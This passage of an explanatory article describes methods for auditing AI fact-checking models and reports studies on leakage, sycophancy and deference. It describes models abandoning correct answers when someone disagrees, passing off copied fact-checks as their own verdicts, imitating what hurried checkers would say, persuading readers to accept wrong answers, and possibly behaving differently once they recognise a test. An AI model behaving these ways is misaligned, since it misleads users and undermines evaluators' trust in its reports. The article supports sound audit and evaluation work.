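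Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found an even larger effect in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Annotators and GPT-5 separately flagged passages as containing errors. Only 2% of GPT-5's flags were correct when measured against the labels on which all the annotators agreed, but the figure rose to 90% after medical experts adjudicated the disputed passages. A typical annotator caught only about a fifth of the errors.

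The 90% figure is probably slightly too high, because GPT-5 had helped choose the passages that the experts examined. When Cecil and Freedman ran it again without sending the new errors it reported to the experts, it did less well. They also added 35 passages in which they had tried to plant an error. Re-examining only the disagreements would have missed these, because neither GPT-5 nor any annotator had reported an error in them.

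### An audit with the labels hidden

Automatic tools now supply many of the labels researchers use to train and grade models, and these labels need auditing too. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked VeriScore, a tool that extracts claims from a text and labels each one as supported or unsupported by web search results. Two of the researchers separately judged the same 300 claims, half labeled supported and half unsupported, without seeing the labels. They could also answer that the evidence didn't settle a claim. The sample therefore included claims on which they agreed with the tool.

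The two researchers agreed with each other on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, even though they counted unsettled claims as unsupported. If VeriScore rejected half of the claims in a model's answers and the same rates applied, about 66% of the claims would actually be supported, not 50%. A model trained to score well on such a tool could lose points for correct statements.

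The audit tested how well VeriScore assesses evidence, but not how often the search missed evidence, because the researchers, like VeriScore, judged claims from web search results and did no searching of their own. Amatya and colleagues tested the search separately by checking claims from biographies against Wikipedia, which supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. An adjudicator limited to Wikipedia would reject many claims that a wider search would confirm.

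### Adjudicators who lean to one side

Adjudicators also make mistakes, but random mistakes do limited harm. If they misjudge 10% of the accurate model's 140 disagreements, at the same rate whichever side is right, they will side with the model in about 90 cases instead of 95. Its measured lead will shrink from 5 points to 4. Mistakes that favour one side are much more dangerous. They can occur because the model is persuasive or because the adjudicators share assumptions with the first checkers.

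The mimic loses 27 of its 30 disagreements with the checkers. If its explanations persuaded adjudicators to side with it on 13 of those 27, it would win 16 to 14 and appear more accurate than the checkers. This could easily happen, since hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' study approved up to 70% of a trained model's wrong answers.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used a design that could cause this problem. The researchers asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find unsupported statements in news summaries from two benchmarks. Two of the researchers then re-examined cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree, and they could see the label and both models' reasons while deciding. If the two researchers disagreed, a majority vote settled the case, and each model had a vote. When both models had opposed the label,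 the final decision sided with the models in 71% of cases on one benchmark and 87% on the other.

The researchers also treated the original label as correct whenever the models agreed with it. On the smaller benchmark of 235 summaries, the share on which both models matched the label rose by 6.4 points after adjudication. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would increase agreement, because adjudication can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Both models' verdicts differed from the label on 21 of these summaries, so tossing a coin for each would have produced about 4.5 of those 6.4 points on average.

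The models may still have been right in most of these cases, and their reasons may have helped the adjudicators notice real errors. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study became much more accurate after weighing evidence from AI agents, so hiding all of a model's evidence would waste useful information.

A better solution is to show adjudicators the arguments only after they have given a first verdict. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts first judged a passage on their own, then read comments from the annotators and GPT-5, and then revised their verdicts. Some reported an error only after reading the comments. Cecil and Freedman warn that a convincing but wrong comment could have undue influence, but recording the verdict at each stage at least shows where that may have happened. An auditor could also show the arguments to only half of the adjudicators, chosen at random, and compare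 the two groups' verdicts on claims whose answers the auditor already knows.

Adjudicators who share the first checkers' assumptions cause the opposite error. The accurate model is right on 95 of the disputed claims, where the checkers were wrong. If adjudicators repeated 26 of those 95 mistakes, they would side with the checkers by 71 to 69, and the model would appear less accurate than the checkers. More time would not help adjudicators who relied on the same sources as the checkers, as with PolitiFact's withdrawn verdict on Li-Meng Yan's claim.

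An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing adjudicators with different training or political views, and by asking them to start from original records rather than earlier fact-checks. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical experts looking at the same passage agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers 67%. Both figures come from passages that somebody had disputed or that were thought to contain an error, so they don't show how often such people would agree on ordinary claims. When adjudicators still disagree after comparing their evidence, the auditor should publish the split rather than settle it by majority vote, which would create another human verdict for a model to copy.

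## Test whether the model needs the checkers' published verdict

Adjudication can show that a model gave the right verdict, but not how the model reached it. The model may have weighed the evidence, or it may have found PolitiFact's article and repeated the rating at the top. Researchers use the word leakage when the checkers' own verdict is present in a model's training data or search results. A model can also match the checkers without any leakage, by guessing from how a claim is worded or who made it. An auditor can test for each of these shortcuts:

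| How a model can get the label without checking | Test |
|---|---|
| **Finding the fact-check by search** | Block fact-checking sites and pages that repeat their verdicts |
| **Remembering it from training** | Use claims newer than the training data |
| **Guessing from the claim's wording** | Withhold the evidence and see whether the agreement rate falls |
| **Guessing from the source's reputation** | Mask the speaker or outlet |

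### Finding the fact-check by search

Some evidence exists only because a fact-checker wrote it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a false claim that making the COVID-19 vaccine could kill half a million sharks. Nobody had a reason to write that the vaccine would not kill sharks until fact-checkers looked into the claim. Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false claims. The checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. In 49, they had to trace the claim to its source and show that its basis was mistaken or not credible.

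They then looked for leakage in MultiFC, a dataset whose creators had gathered evidence through Google. Of about 16,000 misinformation claims, 69.7% came with a search result that linked to a fact-checking site or contained a telltale phrase. The researchers read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks in 32. A model they trained on this evidence matched PolitiFact's rating on 59.3% of the claims with a detected leak and on 25.9% of the others.

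Blocking fact-checking sites is not enough, because other pages repeat their verdicts. One leak in MultiFC was a Pinterest page that said it was fake news that the singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group. An auditor should also search every page the model opens for phrases that reveal a verdict.

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) designed *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, to keep the checkers' verdicts from leaking into the evidence. Annotators could not use the fact-check itself as evidence, and their search tool was meant to return only pages older than the claim. The paper calls this protection approximate, because annotators used the fact-check's date when they couldn't find the claim's, and Google sometimes got a page's date wrong. About 6% of the answers in one part of the dataset still came from fact-checking sites, mostly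 because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

Date limits have proved unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 41% of them, at least one page directly revealed an answer that nobody could have known by the cutoff date. The figure for DuckDuckGo was 55%. Some of these pages had an old date but newer content, such as an update or a box of links to recent stories.

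*BioStudyBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that work with biomedical studies, uses stricter controls. It double-checks the date of every search result, blocks the pages of the study in question and turns off general web search. None of the 8,071 records its agents retrieved had a date after the cutoff. But *ClaimCheck* (2025) points out that chatbots with built-in web search do not accept a cutoff date.

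A date limit also removes genuine evidence that appeared later. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured the effect of this later evidence on AVeriTeC after removing links to fact-checking sites. The model Qwen3-14B matched 78.2% of the labels when it was given only evidence that could be dated to before the claim, and 84.4% when it was given all the evidence. But the researchers could find no earlier evidence for more than half of the claims, so the model had nothing to read for those claims under the date limit. For the claims that had earlier evidence, the gap was 3.1 points.

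An auditor who wants to find out whether a model copies checkers should block their verdicts and leave the other evidence in place, including evidence published after the claim. Later evidence can be a good reason to change a verdict, as the reports on Syria's chemical weapons were for Kerry's claim. Using it is a fault only if the test is meant to show what a model could have known when the claim was new.

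### How much of the score comes from reading the answer

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information". The researchers then repeated the test, this time giving each model the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles. These are the agreement rates for five of the models, with six summaries per claim:

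| | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 27% | 86% |
| **o1 (reasoning)** | 42% | 87% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 26% | 85% |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning)** | 31% | 85% |
| **GPT-4o Search (web search)** | 77% | 92% |

The models did badly from memory, and reasoning usually helped only a little. The low scores probably understate how well the models could tell true claims from false ones, because a model got no credit for answering "False" when PolitiFact's rating was "Pants on Fire". Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot but not Google's, which rarely cited sources.

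The models' gain from the summaries could have come entirely from copying PolitiFact's verdicts. Each summary ended with the verdict, and for 98% of claims the six summaries included the one for that exact claim. A program that copied the verdict from the right summary would have matched PolitiFact on up to 98% of claims, more than any of the models did. DeVerna and colleagues conclude from the gain that models are held back mainly by a lack of access to the right information, but their experiment can't show how much of the gain came from weighing evidence.

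Some evidence suggests that the models did not blindly copy PolitiFact's ratings. Even with the summaries, GPT-4o Search gave the rating "Pants on Fire" to only 64% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated that way. A missing summary can explain at most about half of these misses. In the rest, the model was given PolitiFact's rating and chose a different one, probably "False" in most cases. But both ratings mean the claim is false, so this is weak evidence that the model would overrule a checker who got the facts wrong.

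The gain from web search may also come from finding the checkers' published verdict. When given no summaries, GPT-4o Search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of all its answers and 72% of those that contained a link.

Deleting the last line of each summary would not be enough to fix the experiment. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries with the verdict in view, and its instructions told it to focus on the article's main conclusion. A better design would run each model four times on the same claims:

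1. With no evidence.
2. With web search, but with fact-checks and copies of them blocked.
3. With the evidence the checkers gathered, stripped of their verdict and conclusions.
4. With the complete fact-check.

If the agreement rate rises between the second run and the third, the model needed evidence it couldn't find itself. That evidence may have been inaccessible to it, since checkers interview people and some official sites block bots. If the rate rises between the third run and the fourth, the gain comes from reading the checkers' conclusions. Fact-checks with deliberately altered verdicts would then show whether the model follows those conclusions when they are wrong.

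### Asking before the fact-check exists

Blocking websites doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Schlichtkrull and colleagues put their newest claims in the test set so that a model whose training data ended earlier could not have seen the outcomes. But those claims end in December 2021, and current models were trained on much later data.

Newer datasets have the same problem. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports that only 22 of its test claims appeared after Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ended. If a model matched half of those 22 labels, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate would run from about 31% to 69%. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that changes over time, because models can learn the answers to a fixed one.

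Lu and Setiawan masked the names, places and dates in older claims to look for signs that models remembered them. Working without evidence, Qwen3-14B correctly labelled 42.1% of the true claims before masking and 13.1% after. Its overall agreement rate fell by only 3.2 points, because it now called almost everything false and most of the claims were false. GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017, became more likely to call claims true after masking. Lu and Setiawan conclude that Qwen3-14B had mostly been recalling outcomes.

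That is plausible, but GPT-2-XL is a poor comparison because it would have matched more labels by always answering "false". The model may also have learned about the events rather than anyone's verdict on them. One claim was that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, and a good fact-checker should know that he was.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a 2026 preprint, offers more direct evidence that published fact-checks matter. It tested four models on 63 fabrications from influence operations, some of them foreign. The models correctly rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76% of the rest. An exploratory analysis suggests that the fact-checks affected the models through their training data. However, fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other sources may also have debunked, so the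 fact-checks may not explain the whole difference.

The cleanest test is to ask the model about a claim before any fact-check of it exists. Full Fact began doing this in February 2026. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing the fact-check, and again afterwards. In August 2026, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication, some involving several models, and six from afterwards.

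Many of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all said that an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real, then corrected themselves after the fact-check was published. Some other corrections cited Full Fact's articles. Five of the errors persisted in at least one model. Grok also corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

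These results show that chatbots can depend on a fact-check, but not how often they do. Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate. Other reports may also have appeared between the two rounds of questions. Asking a third time, with the fact-check and its copies blocked, would show whether the fact-check made the difference.

OpenAI objected that the test used its developer service rather than the ordinary ChatGPT, and gave the models links to posts instead of the images themselves. This objection has some force for questions about whether an image is real. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact-checks were already available online, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have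 done without them.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), also from August, was more favourable. The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. Each story had one neutral question and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

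The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Full Fact asked about claims it was still checking, while NPR asked about stories that NewsGuard had already investigated, and graded the answers against NewsGuard's reports. The chatbots in NPR's test may have found existing debunks. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR of cases in which a chatbot found the only debunk, which was in Turkish. Finding a debunk is useful, but it doesn't show that the chatbot could have judged the story alone. All 15 stories in NPR's test were false, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would have had a perfect score.

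### Guessing from the claim's wording

Even a claim that nobody has checked may contain clues to the verdict it will get. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found such clues in FEVER, a dataset of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. They trained a classifier that saw only the claims, and it matched 61.7% of the labels, compared with 33.3% for giving the same answer every time. The annotators had often made a false claim by negating a true one, so 83% of the uses of "did not" were in claims labelled as refuted.

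Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which a claim's wording gives no clue to its label. For example, the claims that Tim Roth is an English actor and that he is an American actor each appear with two texts, one calling him English and the other American. Each claim is therefore supported once and refuted once. A classifier that had matched 86.2% of FEVER's labels when given the evidence got only 58.3% right on the newly written pairs, where chance is 50%. Changing the training to discourage the use of such clues raised this score by about 3 points, and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports gains of up to 9.8 points.

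Real claims also contain clues. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a model trained on claims alone beat one that also saw the accompanying text, on both MultiFC and Liar-Plus, which is built from PolitiFact's claims. The accompanying text in these datasets is often not real evidence, so the result is evidence of a flaw in the datasets as well as in the models.

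Auditors can run the same test on a chatbot by turning off search and supplying only the claim. In Lu and Setiawan's study, Qwen3-14B matched 75.3% of AVeriTeC's labels with no evidence, only 2.9 percentage points less than with evidence from before the claim. Always answering "refuted" would have matched about two thirds of them.

The 75.3% may come from wording, memory or general knowledge. Testing on new claims removes most of the effect of memory, and using equal numbers of true and false claims stops a model from scoring well just by calling most claims false.

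### Guessing from the source's reputation

A model may also judge a claim by who made it. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, studied this with news outlets rather than single claims. They gave six models the text of 2,286 homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. They agreed with it less consistently on outlets it considers reliable, and two models rated about a third of those unreliable.

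The researchers then gave the models only the outlets' web addresses. Gemini's F1 score (maximum 1) fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore reproduce most of the experts' ratings without being given anything the outlets had published. NewsGuard's raters follow a set procedure that covers things like corrections and ownership.

An outlet's reputation is real evidence, and a homepage reveals little about how the outlet corrects its mistakes, so Loru and colleagues may be too harsh when they worry that plausible guesses are replacing verification. Fifty people without special training, who could read the homepage and up to two articles, did no better than chance at matching NewsGuard's ratings of a small set of Italian outlets. But relying on reputation leads to predictable errors. The models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than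 reliable centrist or left-leaning ones, possibly because their training data links right-wing language with misinformation.

For single claims, the test is to replace the speaker's name with a neutral description and see whether the model's verdict changes. DeVerna and colleagues gave every model the speaker's name along with the claim, so some of the models' agreement with PolitiFact may come from the speaker's record. The most informative claims are true ones from unreliable speakers and false ones from reliable speakers, since a model that relies on reputation will get these wrong. The test does not work for a claim such as "I voted against the war", which nobody can check without knowing who said it.

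### When borrowing a verdict is reasonable

Penalising a model for using a fact-check may seem unfair. People look up claims on Snopes, and PolitiFact cited Snopes in its own article about DMX. *Attacks by Content* (2025) points out that looking for an earlier fact-check is a highly effective way to debunk false claims, because they are often repeated, yet research on automated fact-checking treats this as cheating. Even Glockner and colleagues, who documented the leaks, call existing fact-checks highly valuable and want automatic tools to use them.

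When a user asks whether an old rumour is true, a model that finds a careful fact-check and reports it has done the job well. But a new claim has no fact-check yet, so a model that depends on fact-checks is least reliable just as the claim is spreading. You can't detect this weakness from how often the model agrees with checkers on old claims.

Borrowing is also a problem when a model presents the borrowed verdict as its own. Suppose a checker and a model are each right on 90% of true-or-false claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, a verdict they agree on is right 98.8% of the time. If the model has copied the checker, the verdict is right only 90% of the time, and a reader who treats the model as a second opinion will be much too confident.

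A model can avoid misleading people in this way by naming the fact-check it used, giving its date, and stating whether it opened the original sources. The date matters because checkers sometimes withdraw a verdict, as PolitiFact did with its verdict on Li-Meng Yan's claim, and copies of the old article may remain online. In DeVerna and colleagues' test without summaries, GPT-4o Search gave no link in 36% of its answers, so readers could not tell whether the verdict came from a fact-check.

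## Change the opinions and keep the evidence, then do the reverse

Blocking fact-checks shows whether a model needs them. An auditor also has to know what the model does when it is given evidence and somebody's verdict that disagree. Two experiments on the same claims can show this. In the opinion test, the auditor changes the opinion reported in the prompt but keeps the claim and the evidence the same. In the evidence test, the auditor keeps the opinion the same but alters the evidence so that the correct verdict flips. A model that follows the truth should nearly always change its verdict in the evidence test and seldom in the opinion test.

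### Running both tests on the same claims

To test a model on the claim that unemployment fell last year, the auditor gives it an extract from official statistics showing a fall from 5.1% to 4.6% and asks for a verdict. For the opinion test, the auditor adds one sentence to the prompt, such as "I'm sure this is true", "I'm sure this is false", "A labour economist told me this is false" or "PolitiFact rated this false". For the evidence test, the auditor keeps one of these sentences and swaps the two figures, so that the extract shows a rise.

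These imaginary results for four models show why both tests are necessary:

| Verdicts changed, out of 100 claims | Opinion reversed | Evidence reversed | Evidence reversed in a detail that checkers overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows the evidence** | 4 | 94 | 91 |
| **Follows the stated opinion** | 72 | 24 | 22 |
| **Answers from memory** | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **Predicts what hurried checkers would say** | 5 | 92 | 11 |

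The model that answers from memory looks independent in the opinion test, but it ignores the evidence too. An auditor who ran only the opinion test would rank it first.

The model that predicts hurried checkers, the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described, is harder to detect. It does well when the auditor reverses the evidence, because the checkers' verdicts would change too. It fails only when a change in the evidence flips the correct verdict but not the verdict checkers would give. Claims that quote a statistic for a particular year are good for testing this. The auditor writes a pair of extracts, one giving the quoted figure for the right year and the other giving it for the year before. A hurried checker would pass the claim both times. To write such pairs, the auditor must know of a systematic error that the checkers make, so it helps to adjudicate some of their verdicts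 first.

Models also change some answers when they are asked to reconsider but aren't given anyone's opinion. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested five models this way, and between 3.4% and 13.1% of the answers changed. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise the common test of asking "Are you sure?" because it doesn't distinguish sycophancy from this instability. An auditor needs a version of each prompt with no opinion in it, to see how many answers would have changed anyway.

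If the model can search, an opinion may also change which evidence it finds. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that slanted prompts changed about half of the documents retrieved for fact-checking, but shifted the verdicts by only 0 to 4%. The opinion test should therefore use a fixed set of documents, and a second run with search turned on can show whether the opinion affects the search. These results won't carry over to ordinary use if the model recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

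### Altering the evidence

Good altered evidence changes one fact in the original and as little else as possible. VitaminC, a 2021 benchmark, takes its original and altered passages mostly from Wikipedia. It uses over 100,000 revisions in which an editor changed a fact, plus synthetic examples, for a total of more than 400,000 pairs of claims and evidence. As with the pairs about Tim Roth's nationality, the two versions of a passage have nearly the same wording but lead to different verdicts on the claim.

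Language models can now write altered evidence for recent news, but somebody who hasn't seen the original passages should decide which verdict each altered one supports. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) used GPT-4o to help change the names, dates or meaning of passages. One passage described American strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen in March 2025, and the altered version described strikes in Oman in March 2026. That changes too much for an evidence test, because news of strikes in Oman doesn't contradict a claim about Yemen a year earlier. The right verdict would be "not enough evidence" rather than "false".

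The auditor can also take evidence away. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removes supporting facts in stages and checks whether the verdict changes. It finds that when a verdict does not change, the model's memorised knowledge is part of the reason.

A model is sometimes right to reject altered evidence. If many sources in its training data report that unemployment fell, and one extract has been changed to show a rise, doubting the extract is sensible and, in this case, correct. The auditor can avoid this problem by using claims that the training data can't cover, such as the unemployment rate of an invented town. The auditor can also instruct the model to judge only from the documents supplied, but then the test also measures whether the model follows that instruction.

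### A fact-check at odds with its own evidence

The most revealing opinion for a fact-checking model is a published verdict that contradicts the article beneath it. The auditor can take a real fact-check, delete the sentences that give away its conclusion, and write a second version with the evidence reversed. Printing "true" on one copy of each version and "false" on another gives four articles per claim. Suppose a model calls the following shares of claims true:

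| | Article rated "true" | Article rated "false" |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence shows the claim is true** | 97% | 71% |
| **Evidence shows the claim is false** | 34% | 4% |

Reversing the evidence changes the share by an average of 65 points (63 under one rating and 67 under the other). Reversing the rating changes it by an average of 28 points (26 or 30, depending on the evidence). This model relies mainly on the evidence, but it repeats the printed rating on nearly a third of the articles whose rating contradicts their evidence.

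A rating is useful when a reader has nothing else, but it should add little once the model has read the evidence behind it, since the checker reached the rating from the same evidence. The rating may still reflect interviews or documents that the article leaves out, so an auditor shouldn't require its effect to be exactly zero. An effect of 28 points, though, would be hard to justify for articles that set out all their evidence.

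The closest published experiment seems to be *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), which shows that corrupted justifications could mislead a fact-verification model, though much more easily in one direction. The model followed justifications for "refuted" 85.6% of the time and justifications for "supported" only 26.6% of the time. The researchers had masked words that revealed the verdict, but telltale words such as "hoax" and "fake news" remained in the refuting justifications. They also suspect that the model defaulted to assuming that claims under scrutiny are usually false. An auditor should remove telltale words and test every claim in both directions, or a model that merely leans towards "false" will seem to be weighing arguments.

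The model also needs a way to report the contradiction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), which gives models corrupted evidence, includes "conflicting evidence" among the possible verdicts. When a fact-check's rating contradicts its own evidence, the best answer would give the verdict the evidence supports and point out the mismatch.

### When changing an answer helps

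A model that changes its verdict under pressure may be correcting a mistake or abandoning a correct answer. Tang and Lin's experiment separates the two. They collected 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt that was meant to settle the answer. A model answered once, and then reconsidered the same question and excerpt in three separate versions:

1. With no other opinion.
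2. After learning that another assistant had given the opposite answer.
3. After learning that another assistant, specialised in the field, had given the opposite answer.

The other assistant gave no reasons, so the evidence never changed. Disagreement from the "expert" lowered the accuracy of all five models by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Tang and Lin count the datasets' expert labels as the right answers, so if some labels are wrong, some of the changed answers they count as errors are corrections.

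A short derivation shows why accuracy fell. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *h* the share of correct answers the model abandons, and *b* the share of wrong answers it changes. With only two possible answers, changing a wrong one always makes it right. The model therefore gains (1 − *a*)*b* and loses *ah*:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

This is positive only if

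*b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

At 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If the model abandons 5% of its right answers, it loses 45, so it has to correct more than 45 of the 100 wrong ones to improve its accuracy. If it abandons more than 11.1% of its right answers, it loses over 100, and correcting every error would not make up for the loss.

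These are the results after expert disagreement. The last four models are newer, and Tang and Lin tested them on only 250 questions, with different prompts:

| | First accuracy | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
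| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| **Grok 4.5** | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

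Every model changed its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, but only Claude Opus 4.8 did so by a large enough ratio to gain accuracy. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 changed so many right answers that they would have lost accuracy even if they had corrected all their errors. Opus 4.8 corrected four answers and made three new mistakes, so its small gain mainly shows that it seldom changes its answer.

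Describing the other assistant as "specialised" explains only some of the cases in which models abandoned right answers. The description raised the share of right answers that GPT-4o-mini abandoned from 10.0% to 16.9%, but lowered the share for Gemini 2.0 Flash from 12.6% to 10.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 22.0% of its right answers even when the other assistant was anonymous, so most of its losses came from the disagreement itself.

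In a separate test, which isolated the label best, Tang and Lin had the anonymous assistant and the expert give exactly the same two-sentence argument. The expert label made three older models change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often, and four newer models 1.2 to 2.4 points more often. None of the four newer models' increases was statistically significant alone, but together they average 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.3. The label therefore seems to affect newer models less when the assistant gives an argument. When neither assistant gave a reason, GPT-5.6 Terra still changed its answer 6.8 points more often for the expert.

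Telling the models to revise an answer only if the excerpt supported the change helped when the other assistant gave an answer without an argument. Three models then abandoned 76 right answers instead of 171, and their corrections rose from 39 to 45. The instruction helped much less when the other assistant gave an argument, and the four newer models showed no significant benefit in that test. A developer who adds such an instruction to a fact-checking model should test it against people who argue, because users who dislike a verdict often do.

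### How much weight a disagreement deserves

Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because an expert's opinion is evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to tell deference from sycophancy.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a claim is true, and a source that is right 80% of the time calls it false. If the claim is true, the source would make this mistake 20% of the time. If the claim is false, the source would call it false 80% of the time. The probability that the claim is true is now

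(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

The model should become less confident and keep its answer. If it stays at 90%, it has ignored the source, and if it switches to "false", it has given the source too much weight. The size of the right adjustment depends on who disagrees:

| Who calls the claim false | Confidence should fall from 90% to |
|---|---|
| **Someone who is right half the time** | 90% |
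| **A source that is right 80% of the time** | 69% |
| **Two such sources with unrelated mistakes** | 36% |
| **Two such sources, one of which copied the other** | 69% |
| **A source that is right 95% of the time** | 32% |

A single source should change the model's verdict only if the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in that verdict. Several sources together can justify a change even if none would alone, but only if they reached their verdicts independently.

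The same reasoning shows when Tang and Lin's threshold is too high. The quantity *a*/(1 − *a*) is the odds that the first answer is right, which are 9 to 1 at 90% accuracy. Their other assistant contradicted every answer, right or wrong, so its disagreement carried no information and the odds stayed at 9 to 1. A real second opinion disagrees more often when the model is wrong. On 1,000 claims, a source that is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would contradict a 90% accurate model 260 times. The model would be right in 180 of those cases and wrong in 80, which lowers the threshold from 9 to 2.25. The losses Tang and Lin report are therefore a better guide to what happens when a user objects to every unwelcome verdict than to what happens when a competent colleague checks the work.

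The models in their experiment could not know that the other assistant always disagreed, but they did respond to signs of its reliability. When the prompt added that the expert "may be wrong", the share of answers that Claude Sonnet 4 changed fell from 7.8% to 1.4%. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. They attached a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, and the model adopted it more often when its source was described as more accurate. A user's opinion swayed the models more than a neutral third party's, but much less than an expert's or a textbook's. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

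Telling the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that the models agree with users simply to please them. Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy comes from the same process as useful updating, and that the model gives too much weight to an unsupported assertion.

An auditor who looks only at resistance to users may reward stubbornness. By that measure, Claude Opus 5 looks far better than Claude Sonnet 5, because it adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when a trustworthy source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 must have rejected many good corrections. Prompts that discouraged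 sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources.

Applying Bayes' rule to a real model requires numbers for its confidence and the source's reliability. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask the model for its own probabilities, calculate what it should conclude from them, and compare this with what it does conclude. They do this with no opinion in the prompt, then with an unnamed person's opinion, and then with the same opinion stated as the user's own. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of attributing the opinion to the user. They found this effect in forecasts and in moral and cultural judgements. Their measure tests only whether a model's conclusions are consistent with its own estimates, so a model that wrongly considers a poor source reliable could still score well. For fact-checking, an auditor can do better by giving the model a source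 with a known record on similar claims.

### Who holds the opinion and how they put it

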